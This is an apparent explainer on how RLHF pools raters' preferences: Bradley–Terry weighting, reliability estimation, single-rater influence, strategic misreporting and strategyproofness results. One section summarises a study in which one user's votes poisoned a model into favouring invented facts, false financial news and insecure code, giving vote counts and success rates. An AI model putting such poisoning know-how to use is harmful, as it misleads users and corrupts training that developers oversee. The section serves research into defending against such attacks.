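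As with degrees of preference, a stricter transitivity condition can again force a dictator. Suppose that whenever A has the full weight against B, and B has any weight against C, A must have the full weight against C. Let everyone prefer A to B, and let Ana rank A, B, C and Ben rank C, A, B. If Ana has some power of her own, B has some weight against C, so A must have the full weight against C. But Ben prefers C to A, so he must have no power. So only one rater can have power. Sanver and Selçuk also try a condition that makes ties transitive. That condition still allows shared power, as long as no group has a power of exactly 1/2.

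### Four raters put to the test

The table applies these definitions to four raters who might seem to be in charge.

| Rater | Verdict | How the others could overrule her |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 60 per cent of the weight | A dictator, but not a strong one, if the rule compares plain choices pair by pair; not a dictator with weighted scores or a Bradley–Terry reward model | By giving larger score gaps, or through their rankings of other responses |
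| Chloe only breaks ties | Neither a dictator nor an almost-dictator | By producing a majority against her |
| Ana decides first, and others settle her ties | A dictator in Arrow's sense; an almost-dictator in respect of ties | Only where she is indifferent |
| Chloe's order prevails on one profile of scores | A dominant rater | By using more of the scale |

Suppose Ana has a weight of 0.6 and Ben and Chloe have 0.2 each. If they give plain choices and the rule looks at one pair at a time, the response Ana prefers always gets at least 0.6 of the weight, so it wins on every profile. But the pooled preference is weaker than hers whenever Ben or Chloe disagrees with her.

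Ana can lose when raters give scores. If she puts A one point above B, and Ben and Chloe both put B two points above A, the weighted gaps are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. She can also lose in a Bradley–Terry reward model with free scores. Suppose she supplies three labels for every pair and ranks A, B, C, while Ben supplies two and ranks B, C, A. These are the same labels as in the earlier example with five raters, where B scored 1.55 and A scored 1.24. The model therefore ranks B above A, although Ana prefers A and gave most of the labels.

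With equal numbers of labels on every pair, Ana is a dictator, meaning she wins every time, only if her share of the labels is above (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of responses. That is two thirds for three responses and eight ninths for nine. The threshold is this high because Ana may place A just above B, which gives A a lead of one Borda point per label set, while the others put B first and A last, which gives B a lead of m − 1 points per label set.

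As a tie-breaker, Chloe has exactly as much power as each of the other raters. Suppose ten others vote on A against B, and Chloe decides if they split five to five. If the ten voted at random, she would decide about a quarter of the time. The result is always the same as in an ordinary majority vote among all eleven, because her vote could not change the winner after a six to four split, and any eleventh voter would decide after an even split.

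A developer makes one expert a dictator by letting that expert's labels override everyone else's and using the other labels only where the expert marked a tie. If the expert skips a pair instead, filling it in with the others' labels can create a cycle. Suppose Ana prefers A to B and B to C but doesn't label A against C. If the others prefer C to A, the combined labels form a cycle. Consistent ties could not cause this cycle, because if Ana ranked A and C equal, she could not also rank B below A and above C.

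Chloe was a dominant rater because only she used the whole scale. Ana and Ben could have overruled her without changing their rankings. If Ana had given A, B and C scores of 10, 9 and 0, and Ben had given them 0, 10 and 5, the totals would have been 15, 19 and 15, and B would have won.

A rater can also match the pooled order simply because many others agree with her. A developer can check for this by removing her labels and pooling the rest again. Removing Chloe's labels reverses the order.

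## How much weight one rater carries in a trained reward model

Removing a rater's labels and pooling the rest shows whether she changed the result, but does not explain why. The usual training loss ignores who gave each label, so an honest rater has more influence than others only if she gives more labels, labels items that few others label, or states stronger preferences under a loss that uses preference strength. Developers can also deliberately give her labels extra weight, usually because they think she is more reliable.

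### Eighty labels against twenty people

Suppose Ana labels the same two responses 80 times and always chooses A, while twenty other raters label them once each and all choose B. The loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry chance of A equals A's share of the labels, so the fitted lead is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(80/20) = 1.39

A wins, although 20 of the 21 people prefer B. If the developer divides each term of the loss by the number of labels its rater gave, Ana's 80 terms together count as one vote. B then leads by ln(20/1) = 3.0.

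A rater's habits can have the same effect as labeling one comparison 80 times. For example, Ana might label 80 different pairs, each with one response that uses bullet points and one that doesn't. If that is the only consistent difference the reward model can detect between the chosen and rejected responses, her labels act as 80 votes on bullet points.

If all the raters apply the same standard and make only random mistakes, every label is equally informative, and counting people equally wastes most of Ana's labels by reducing their weight. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it falls from 100 labels to about 22. Random mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the disagreement in this example, since Ana never agrees with anyone else. Whether to weight labels or people equally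 depends on whether Ana's eightieth label is new evidence about a shared standard or the same opinion again.

### Labels on topics that others skip

One more label for A would raise its lead by ln(81/80), or 0.012. One more label for B would lower it by ln(21/20), or 0.049, which is four times as much. The reward model already expected A to win, so another win for A tells it little. For a single pair of responses, the effect of one extra label is roughly

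change in lead = surprise / (number of labels × P(A) × P(B))

where surprise is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label. An extra label for B has a surprise of 0.8, and 0.8 / (100 × 0.8 × 0.2) is 0.05. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, derive the general version for linear reward models. The divisor there measures how much all the other labels reveal about the features in question.

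A label therefore has the most influence when it is unexpected and few other labels bear on the same question. With eight labels for A and two for B, the lead would again be 1.39, but one more label for B would lower it by 0.41.

A rater who is the only one to label a topic can completely determine the reward model's preferences on it, depending on what the model learns from other topics. Suppose Chloe supplies all 100 labels on poems and chooses the longer poem 90 times. The other raters supply 900 labels on factual questions and choose the shorter answer 720 times. If the reward model has a separate weight for the length of poems, Chloe's labels alone determine that weight, and longer poems score ln(90/10) = 2.20 higher than shorter ones.

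A model with only one weight for length has to fit all 1,000 comparisons together, and the shorter response won 730 of them. Shorter responses therefore score ln(730/270) = 0.99 higher on every topic, which goes against Chloe's preference on the only topic she labelled. Her labels also affect the factual questions, which she never saw, because shorter answers would have led by 1.39 without her. A large reward model can tell poems from factual answers but also generalises from one to the other, so its behaviour will probably lie between these two cases.

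### Rewarding strong preferences

When the loss uses only choices, Chloe gains nothing by marking a response "much better" instead of "slightly better". A margin changes this. Each label then costs

log(1 + e^(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)))

where the margin m is larger for stronger preferences. Training has to separate two responses further before the cost of a "much better" label becomes small. Meta used a loss of this kind for Llama 2, the family of language models it released in 2023, and removed the margin for Llama 3 a year later.

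Let the margin be 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". If Chloe marks A much better and Ana marks B slightly better, the loss is lowest when A's reward is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 higher than B's. Without margins, the loss would be lowest when the two rewards were equal.

The logistic curve keeps this advantage small. When two responses have equal scores, the gradient that pushes their scores apart has size 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the label's margin. That is 0.5 without a margin, 0.73 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better", and it cannot exceed 1. Two raters who find B slightly better therefore outvote one who finds A much better, though four who find A much better would outvote five who find B slightly better.

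Other ways of using strength limit one rater's influence less. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues also tried multiplying each label's loss by its strength, from 1 to 3. A developer can also train the reward model to predict the raters' scores instead of their choices, minimising the squared error. The best prediction for each response is then its average score, so A's lead over B is the average of the raters' gaps, and the model ranks the responses in the same order as adding up their scores would.

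| Training loss | "Slightly better" labels needed to cancel one "much better" label |
|---|---|
| Plain choices | 1 |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | 1.3 |
| Loss multiplied by 3 and by 1 | 3 |
| Regression on scores, with gaps of five points and one point | 5 |

Under every loss in the table except the first, a rater who habitually uses the ends of the scale carries more weight on every pair she labels.

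### Weighting raters by accuracy

Some comparisons have a correct answer, such as which of two responses gives the right date for a battle. Raters then differ in accuracy, and probability theory determines how much weight each should have. Assume that the two answers are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, that raters make mistakes independently, and that each rater is right with some probability p, whichever answer is correct. If she chooses A, the odds that A is correct are multiplied by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote with

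weight = ln(p/(1 − p))

A rater who is right 99 per cent of the time has a weight of 4.60, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.85. The first rater can outvote five raters of the second kind, whose weights total 4.24, but not six, whose weights total 5.08. A rater who is right 50 per cent of the time has a weight of zero. A rater who is right less often than that has a negative weight, because her choice of A is evidence for B.

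These weights are very sensitive to small differences in accuracy near 100 per cent. At 98 per cent, the expert's weight would be 3.89, and the five others would outvote her. On a test of 100 questions, one mistake separates 98 from 99 per cent. A rater who made no mistakes on the test would appear to have infinite weight, so she would outvote any number of fallible colleagues. A common remedy is to add one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to every rater's record. A perfect score on the 100 questions then gives a weight of ln(101/1) = 4.62.

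Developers often have no answer key from which to calculate p. Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 that estimates the raters' accuracy and the correct answers together. It usually starts from a majority vote and then repeats two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

- Estimate the answers. The probability that k is the correct answer to an item is proportional to how common k is overall, times the chance that each rater would have given the label she gave if k were correct.
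- Estimate the raters. For each rater, calculate how often she answers j when the correct answer is k, counting each item in proportion to the current probability that k is correct.

The method alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating the raters' error rates, using each to improve the other until neither changes. It keeps a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so a rater who often overlooks factual errors but never invents them gets much weight when she reports an error and little when she reports none.

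*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid–Skene estimation with majority voting on products with known categories, using three, five or seven simulated votes per item. Dawid–Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight a little each time she agreed with the consensus, was barely better than majority voting. Even mediocre raters agree with the consensus more often than not, so the typical mediocre rater reached the maximum weight, as the typical expert did. Part of Dawid–Skene's advantage came from detecting raters who voted adversarially. Without those raters, its advantage over majority voting fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 points.

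The strategy-research paper also describes GLAD, a model that accounts for the difficulty of each item. In GLAD, a rater's chance of being right, p, is 1/(1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). The best weight, ln(p/(1 − p)), is then ability times easiness, so an expert has less absolute weight on a hard question but the same weight relative to her colleagues.

### When there is no correct answer

Dawid–Skene estimation is not given the correct answers, so it estimates each rater's accuracy from agreement among raters. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on ten comparisons, while Chloe, who likes blunt responses, disagrees with them on eight of the ten. Starting from the majority vote, the method estimates her accuracy at 20 per cent. Her weight is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, so each of her labels counts against the response she prefers.

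Treating Chloe's labels as evidence for the opposite choice is sensible if the comparisons are about facts such as the dates of battles, because a rater who is wrong four times out of five usually picks the false answer. But if the comparisons are about tone, Chloe hasn't made any mistakes, and the method is counting her minority taste as support for the majority's.

Whether it is fair to judge raters by how often they agree with others depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement, raters who provide evidence, and raters who have authority in their own right. The paper places InstructGPT in the first group, partly because OpenAI's screening counted against applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. Screening gives each applicant a reliability weight of zero or one, which is reasonable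 if the aim is to copy the researchers' standard. But if a rater's preferences count because she is one of the people the model will serve, disagreeing with others is no reason to give her less weight.

A developer could instead filter raters by how consistent each one is with herself, which avoids penalising unusual opinions but still changes the result. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters judged how harmful responses were on a scale from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Demographic and ideological differences explained little or none of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't seem to indirectly exclude a particular group. The paper leaves open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

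Reliability can also enter the Bradley–Terry formula directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) discusses a version in which each rater has her own precision, b:

P(she prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−b × (r(A) − r(B))))

A rater with a high precision b nearly always chooses the response with the higher shared score. When two responses have equal scores, her label pushes the scores apart b times as strongly as the label of a rater with precision 1. The paper notes that a single number per rater can be too restrictive, because the same person may be highly reliable on some types of prompts and much less so on others. For example, an expert programmer's extra weight would also apply to her judgements of poetry.

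### A lottery among the raters

With ordinary unweighted training, there is a way to state each rater's share of the outcome exactly, if some strong assumptions hold. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure a model's effect on a person by the utility she gets from its choices, compared with tossing a coin between the two responses:

effect on Chloe = average over prompts of (Chloe's utility for A − her utility for B) × (P(model chooses A) − 1/2)

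They then show that the pooled model's effect on Chloe, or on anyone else, is a weighted average:

effect of the pooled model = sum over raters of (rater's share of the labels × effect of a model that follows her preferences alone)

If Ana gives 10 per cent of the labels, a tenth of the pooled model's benefit or harm to each person comes from the model that would have been trained on her labels alone.

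The proof uses a balance condition like the one behind the Borda result. When the loss is minimized, the average features of winning responses are the same under the reward model's predictions as in the recorded data. The recorded wins mix the raters' choices in proportion to their labels. Since each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features, the balance also holds for utility.

This result requires utilities and reward scores to be linear in the same fixed set of features, and every rater to choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The prompts and pairs must be as common in use as they were in training, and each rater's share of the labels must be the same for every prompt and pair. If the shares vary, the result must be calculated separately for each prompt, using the shares of the raters who labelled it. If only one rater labels poems, for example, only that rater affects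 the result for poems. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that the result is exact if training adjusts only a linear final layer, and approximate if training also changes the features.

If each rater always gives the same answer to the same comparison, the pooled model has the same average effect as a lottery in which each rater's chance of deciding the outcome equals her share of the labels. Economists call this lottery a random dictatorship. Ana gave 80 of the 100 labels, so the reward model predicts her choice, A, with a probability of 0.8. Drawing one of the 100 labels at random and following its rater's preference would select A with the same probability.

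However, the identity describes a model that chooses responses with the probabilities the reward model predicts. Reinforcement learning usually favours the higher-scoring response more strongly than that. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that wrote A and B equally often, the 1.39 lead of Ana's preferred response becomes odds of about a million to one. Ana gave 80 per cent of the labels, but her preference then decides practically every choice.

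Wojtowicz and colleagues also used real choices to estimate how removing each rater would change everyone else's welfare. To check the precision of these estimates, they randomly split each rater's labels in half and estimated the influences separately from each half. For 2,387 raters who compared language-model responses, averaging 57 comparisons each, the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.39. The correlation was 0.08 for people judging trolley problems, with 69 comparisons each, and 0.90 in a study of kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons each. With a few dozen labels per rater, it is hard to tell who influenced whom, even when the influences are simple to calculate.

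### Where pooling departs from the average preference

The lottery weights each rater by her labels, not by how much she cares. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) compare pooled training with the target they consider most natural, the average of everyone's reward scores.

In one of their examples, three equally common types of people read summaries of different lengths.

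| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average score, but pooled training ranks them first. One type of rater prefers short to medium by three points and chooses short 95 per cent of the time. The other two types prefer medium by one point, and each chooses it 73 per cent of the time. Medium therefore wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with short.

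A preference three times as strong moved the choices only about twice as far from an even split. The logistic curve flattens out, so plain choices understate strong preferences compared with weak ones. Shirali and colleagues express this as an approximation. If σ is the logistic function and a gap is one person's score for A minus her score for B, then

share choosing A ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gaps

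The second derivative σ″ is negative when the average gap favours A and positive when it favours B, so disagreement pushes the share back towards one half. In the comparison of short with medium, the average gap of 0.33 alone would give short 58 per cent of the choices. The variance term lowers this to 51 per cent, close to the actual 49.7.

This small error has a large effect on the trained model. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that wrote all three lengths equally often, the trained model would write medium summaries 36 per cent of the time after pooled training, but less than 2 per cent of the time after training on the average scores.

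The pooled order can also depend on how often the developer shows each response. In another example from the paper, one type of person scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. It also ranks first in pooled training when the third response makes up 2 per cent of the responses shown, but the first response overtakes it when that share rises to 4 per cent. To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the pooled ranking on 306 of the questions, and the top option on 136.

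Collecting more anonymous labels would not solve the problem. Suppose A and B each win half the labels. Everyone might be indifferent, making the average gap zero. Or a third of people might prefer A by 3.23 points while the rest prefer B by one point, putting A 0.41 points ahead on average. Both cases would produce the same even split. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who gave which label.

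Knowing which labels came from the same person already helps, because it allows a developer to estimate the variance in the formula above. If every type of person labels every pair, a developer can recover the average exactly by training only on unanimous pairs. The odds that three raters all choose A, rather than all choosing B, are

e^(first gap) × e^(second gap) × e^(third gap) = e^(sum of the gaps)

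and the sum divided by three is the average. But this discards every disagreement. The paper proves that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly, as DPO does, must also discard them if it is to recover the average.

Shirali and colleagues tested the idea on chatbot responses, using three simulated types of rater who cared only about length. Reward models trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average score on 89.6 per cent of test pairs, and those trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9 per cent. The improvement is modest, and real people's preferences rarely depend on length alone.

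The average isn't a neutral target either. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation a social and policy question. Like any sum of scores, the average also depends on a point meaning the same thing for every rater. Bradley–Terry scores reflect how consistently someone chooses, so a careful labeler and someone who cares deeply can produce the same large gaps between scores, and the average would give both extra weight.

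### Two votes out of 57,477

The best-known evidence that a few labels can change a result comes from leaderboards. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to a prompt and vote for the better one. The site then uses the votes to fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 was enough to change which model ranked first.

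Huang and colleagues estimated the influence of each vote with a formula like the one for a single label, then removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. They used this method because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Refitting the scores confirmed every reversal they report, but the method could miss others.

In the two votes, one version of OpenAI's GPT-4 lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. The fitted scores made these losses very unlikely, so each lowered that version's score by almost as much as a single vote can. Without the two votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 that had been narrowly ahead.

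Other rankings were harder to change. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, changing the winner took 92 votes out of 3,355. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the better questions may explain the difference. They also recommend asking voters how confident they are, and say Chatbot Arena's formula could use the answers as weights. Weighting votes this way might reduce noise, but it would give more influence to voters who always claim to be certain.

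These results don't transfer directly to reward models. A ranking changes abruptly when two close scores cross, even if neither has moved much. A small change in a reward model's scores produces only a small change in the trained model's probabilities, although a low β magnifies it. The votes were also chosen to have the greatest possible effect, whereas many of one rater's labels merely confirm what the other raters said.

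A leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena has one score for each model, usually based on hundreds or thousands of votes. A reward model must score an unlimited number of responses, most of which nobody has labelled, and even a labelled response may have only one label. A single rater could therefore matter much more to a reward model than any voter does to the leaderboard, particularly if she labelled many similar responses.

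Researchers can also estimate such effects in reward models. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to trace a reward model's behaviour back to individual labels. The researchers used it to look for labels they had deliberately reversed in an Anthropic dataset, and to bring a simulated novice's labels closer to a simulated expert's. To measure the influence of one real rater, a developer would have to add up the effects of all her labels.

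## What one strategic rater can do, and rules that limit it

A rater who knows how the developer pools scores may get a better result by misreporting her preferences. When the developer adds up Ana, Ben and Chloe's honest scores, A gets 15 points, B 11 and C 19, so C, Ana's least favourite response, wins. If Ana keeps her ranking but exaggerates her scores from 6, 5 and 4 to 10, 5 and 0, A beats C by 19 points to 15.

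A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Most such rules let one rater alone decide the outcome.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and nobody is a dictator, then someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. The theorem holds whether or not people may report ties. A dictator here always gets her favourite among the options that can win, whereas Arrow's dictator controls the whole pooled ranking.

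With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option you like less can only hurt you.

A short argument shows how a dictator appears when two raters, Ana and Ben, choose among three responses. Their rule is strategyproof and picks any response they both put first. Once Ana has reported her ranking, Ben's menu is the set of responses he can still bring about by varying his own report. He always gets his favourite from the menu, since otherwise he could gain by reporting something else. The menu always includes Ana's favourite, because Ben could copy her ranking.

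Ben's menu depends only on which response Ana ranks first. Suppose two rankings with A at the top gave Ben different menus, and only the first included C. If Ben ranked C, A, B, Ana's first ranking would lead to C and her second to A. If the first were her true ranking, she could gain by reporting the second.

The menu also can't contain exactly two responses. Suppose it contains only A and B when Ana puts A first. If her ranking is A, C, B and Ben's is C, B, A, the winner is B. Ana prefers C, and she could get it by putting C first, as Ben does.

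So the menu contains either Ana's favourite alone or all three responses. Its size can't depend on which response is her favourite. If putting A first left Ben only A, while putting B first left him all three, Ana would have a reason to lie when she ranked B, A, C and Ben put C first. Her true ranking would lead to C, her last choice, but claiming to prefer A would lead to A. So either the menu is always Ana's favourite alone and she is the dictator, or it always contains all three responses and Ben is.

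The problem remains when raters give scores instead of rankings. Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general one that covers any procedure in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome, including scoring. If there are three or more possible outcomes and no rater is a dictator, at least one rater must sometimes guess what the others will do to know which scores serve her best.

### Letting chance decide

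A trained model gives each response some probability instead of always choosing the same one, so a theorem about single winners doesn't fully cover it. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, extended the theorem to rules that turn rankings into lotteries, assuming people compare lotteries by expected utility.

One strategyproof method is to draw a ballot at random and choose its first option. Another is to draw two options at random and take a majority vote between them. Gibbard called both unattractive, but proved that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of rules, each of which either counts only one person's ballot or allows only two fixed options to win.

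Drawing two options at random can produce a winner that everybody dislikes. If the rule must never choose an option that everyone ranks below some other option, only random dictatorship remains, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding. If there must also never be another lottery that everyone would prefer, the only possibility is plain dictatorship, the special case in which one person's chance is 100 per cent.

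*Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) shows why people might unanimously reject a random dictatorship. Suppose 1,000 people choose among 1,001 options. Each has a different favourite, but all have the same second choice. A random dictatorship never selects that second choice. If a person's favourite is worth 1 to her, the shared second choice 0.9 and everything else 0, the random dictatorship gives her an expected utility of 0.001, while the second choice would give everyone 0.9.

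Graded preferences would reveal how good the second choice is, but they don't help here. With at least three options, any strategyproof rule that always selects a unanimous favourite must be a random dictatorship, so it can't use the strength of people's preferences even if they report utilities. This is an unpublished theorem by Hylland, for which Dutta and colleagues give a new proof.

The theorem assumes that differences in utility can be arbitrarily small. If every nonzero difference is at least some fixed size, strategyproof rules other than random dictatorship exist. As that minimum approaches zero, these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. A five-point scale doesn't create this exception, because the minimum applies to raters' actual utilities, not to the numbers they can enter.

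Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels produce many ties. Gibbard points out that his classification fails when people may report ties, because a dictator can let a "prime henchman" choose among the options she ranks equally without giving anyone a reason to lie. But such a rule must still behave like one of his mixtures whenever nobody has a tie. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no extension of random dictatorship to rankings with ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

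### One dishonest rater in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a dishonest rater can do to a trained model. In its set-up, each of k raters labels n pairs of responses chosen by the developer. A rater's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and an honest rater chooses between responses with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model gives for her weights. A strategic rater invents a different set of weights and labels as if they were her own. She cares only about her own utility from the trained model's responses, while the developer wants to maximise social welfare, the average utility of all the raters.

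Suppose Ana cares only about humour and Ben only about detail, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while response B scores 0.75 on humour and 0 on detail. The raters' utilities add up to 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a developer who chooses the response with the highest total picks A. Ana can change this by pretending to dislike detail as much as Ben likes it. Her reported utility for A falls to 0, which reduces A's total to 0.5. B's total is still 0.75, so the developer picks B, and Ana's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

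This lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a published method that estimates each rater's weights separately and maximises a cautious estimate of the total. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the utility of the worst-off rater. Suppose Ben now gives humour and detail a weight of 0.5 each. A gives both raters a utility of 0.5, while B gives Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.375, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses A. If Ana again claims to dislike detail, A appears to give her zero utility, and MaxMin-RLHF switches to B.

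Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one lie destroys almost all the welfare. A version with five raters has three features, and none of the raters cares about the third.

| Response | Accuracy | Humour | Rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9999 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |

Four raters give accuracy a weight of 1 and ignore the rest, and Ana does the same with humour. A is worth 3.9996 in total and B only 0.01. Suppose the method allows weights of up to 4, and Ana claims to give rhyme a weight of 4 and nothing else any weight. B's reported total is then 3.9998, so B beats A. Ana gains 0.01, and the other four lose all of the 3.9996 they would have had from A.

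The paper concludes that the resulting model "can be almost arbitrarily bad" even if only one rater lies. But this is a worst case that depends on the honest raters having mild preferences. In that case, with k raters, each honest rater uses only 1/(k − 1) of the permitted strength, so one liar at full strength can match all the others combined. If the four honest raters in the table had also given accuracy a weight of 4, A's total would have been about 16 and Ana's lie would have failed.

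The damage also depends on the pooling method. Suppose the developer pooled plain choices between A and B, with equal numbers of labels from all five raters. The four honest raters would choose A 73 per cent of the time and Ana would never choose it, so A would still win 58 per cent of the labels. Raters can't express a weight of 4 with a plain choice, which limits the effect of both lies and sincere strong preferences.

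### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that preventing such lies can lower welfare as much as allowing them. For any strategyproof method with k raters, there are preferences for which it achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare, or about one fifth with five raters.

The proof turns an ordinary vote into an RLHF problem. It uses one prompt and gives each response its own feature, so raters can value the responses in any way. Each rater values her favourite at 1, her second choice at just under 1 and all the others at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if the method doesn't use chance, it must either have a dictator or choose between two fixed responses.

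Suppose Ana is the dictator and ranks A first and B second, while the other four raters rank B first and A last. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice 0.99 and a last choice 0, B has a total value of 4.99, but the method chooses A, which has a total value of 1. The average value per rater is 0.2 instead of almost 1, a loss of about four fifths. With k raters, the loss is about (k − 1)/k. A method that chooses between two fixed responses does even worse when all the raters place almost no value on either.

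Adding randomness to the rule doesn't remove the limit. If all five raters have different favourites but the same second choice, as in the example with 1,000 people, the second choice is worth 4.95 in total. A random dictatorship always picks somebody's favourite, which is worth about 1. Mixing in votes between two random responses doesn't help either, because with enough responses, at least one is very unlikely to be drawn, and it could be the shared second choice.

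The abstract's claim that any strategyproof method "must perform k-times worse than the optimal policy" is too strong. The proof gives an upper limit on what such a method can guarantee across all possible sets of preferences. If the raters mostly agree, following any one of them may lose little. The proof also assumes that raters can hold any preferences, so a developer who knows more about their preferences may be able to do better.

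### How much one user's votes changed a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a single user could influence an actual language model. The simulated user could write prompts and vote responses up or down, but could not write the responses. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on these votes combined with ordinary feedback. They then asked the model new questions and recorded how often it assigned a higher probability to the answer the user had promoted than to a correct or safe one.

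| What the user promoted | User's votes | Other votes | Result without the user's votes | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51–65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure program code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the change. For financial news, 250 votes were enough to bring the result to about 75 per cent.

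The researchers set the user's share of the training data at 10 per cent in the main tests and 40 per cent in the test with program code, so these experiments don't show that one user of a commercial chatbot has this much influence. If a company trained on a million votes, 200 of them would be 0.02 per cent.

The result depends on more than the user's share of the votes. In the tests with financial news, increasing the other votes from 2,000 to 10,000 cut that share from 33 to 9 per cent, but the result fell only from 85 to 73 per cent. The other votes were about unrelated subjects, so they did little to contradict the user. They also came from a dataset on which the model had already been trained, so they probably had less effect than new feedback would have.

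Hilel and colleagues note that they tested only one small model and a handful of false claims, and that companies may already filter out such votes. Their original experiments used only one training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. The 2026 conference version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effect also occurs with DPO.

### Honest or exaggerating?

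A rule that limits lies also limits honest raters with strong preferences, because a lie and an honest strong preference can produce the same label. Suppose four raters value response A at 1 and response B at 0. A fifth rater, Ana, values A at 0 and claims that B is worth 10 to her. Her label is the same whether B is worth 10 to her or only 0.01.

| Rule | Choice | Total value if Ana is honest | Total value if she is exaggerating |
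|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the reported values | B | 10 | 0.01 |
| Take a majority vote, or the median gap | A | 4 | 4 |
| Random dictatorship | A with an 80% chance | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Adding up the values is the best rule if Ana is honest, but it is disastrous if she isn't. A majority vote gives her no reason to lie, but it ignores how much she might have at stake. Which rule is better depends on how often extreme reports are sincere, and we can't tell that from the labels alone.

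### One model per rater

A developer can remove the advantage of giving many labels by fitting a separate reward model for each rater and averaging the results with equal weight. A rater who labels a thousand pairs then gets a more accurate model of her preferences but no more weight in the average.

A rater can still exaggerate her preferences. By choosing the funnier response 99 per cent of the time instead of 73, she raises its fitted lead from 1.0 to 4.6. If she always chooses it, the lead has no limit, so the developer must impose a maximum or rescale everyone's scores. The lie about rhyme succeeded even though each rater had her own model and a maximum weight.

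Fitting a separate model to each person also takes many more labels, since each person must supply enough to fit their own model, and a model with more features needs more labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate preferences for 2,387 people who compared language-model responses, but they reduced each response to 15 features, while a large reward model uses thousands.

### Taking the median

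If nine raters score a response at 5 and one scores it at 10, the mean is 5.5 and the median is 5. If the tenth rater could enter 1,000, the mean would be 104.5, but the median would still be 5.

The median is strategyproof if each rater wants the pooled score to be as close as possible to her own. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe's true scores are 4, 6 and 9, so the median is 6. Chloe wants a higher result, but raising her score changes nothing, and lowering it below 6 moves the median further from 9. To set a length, for example, a developer could ask each rater for her ideal number of words and use the median.

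Raters usually care about which response wins, however, and then the median can be manipulated.

| Rater | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 9 | 6 |
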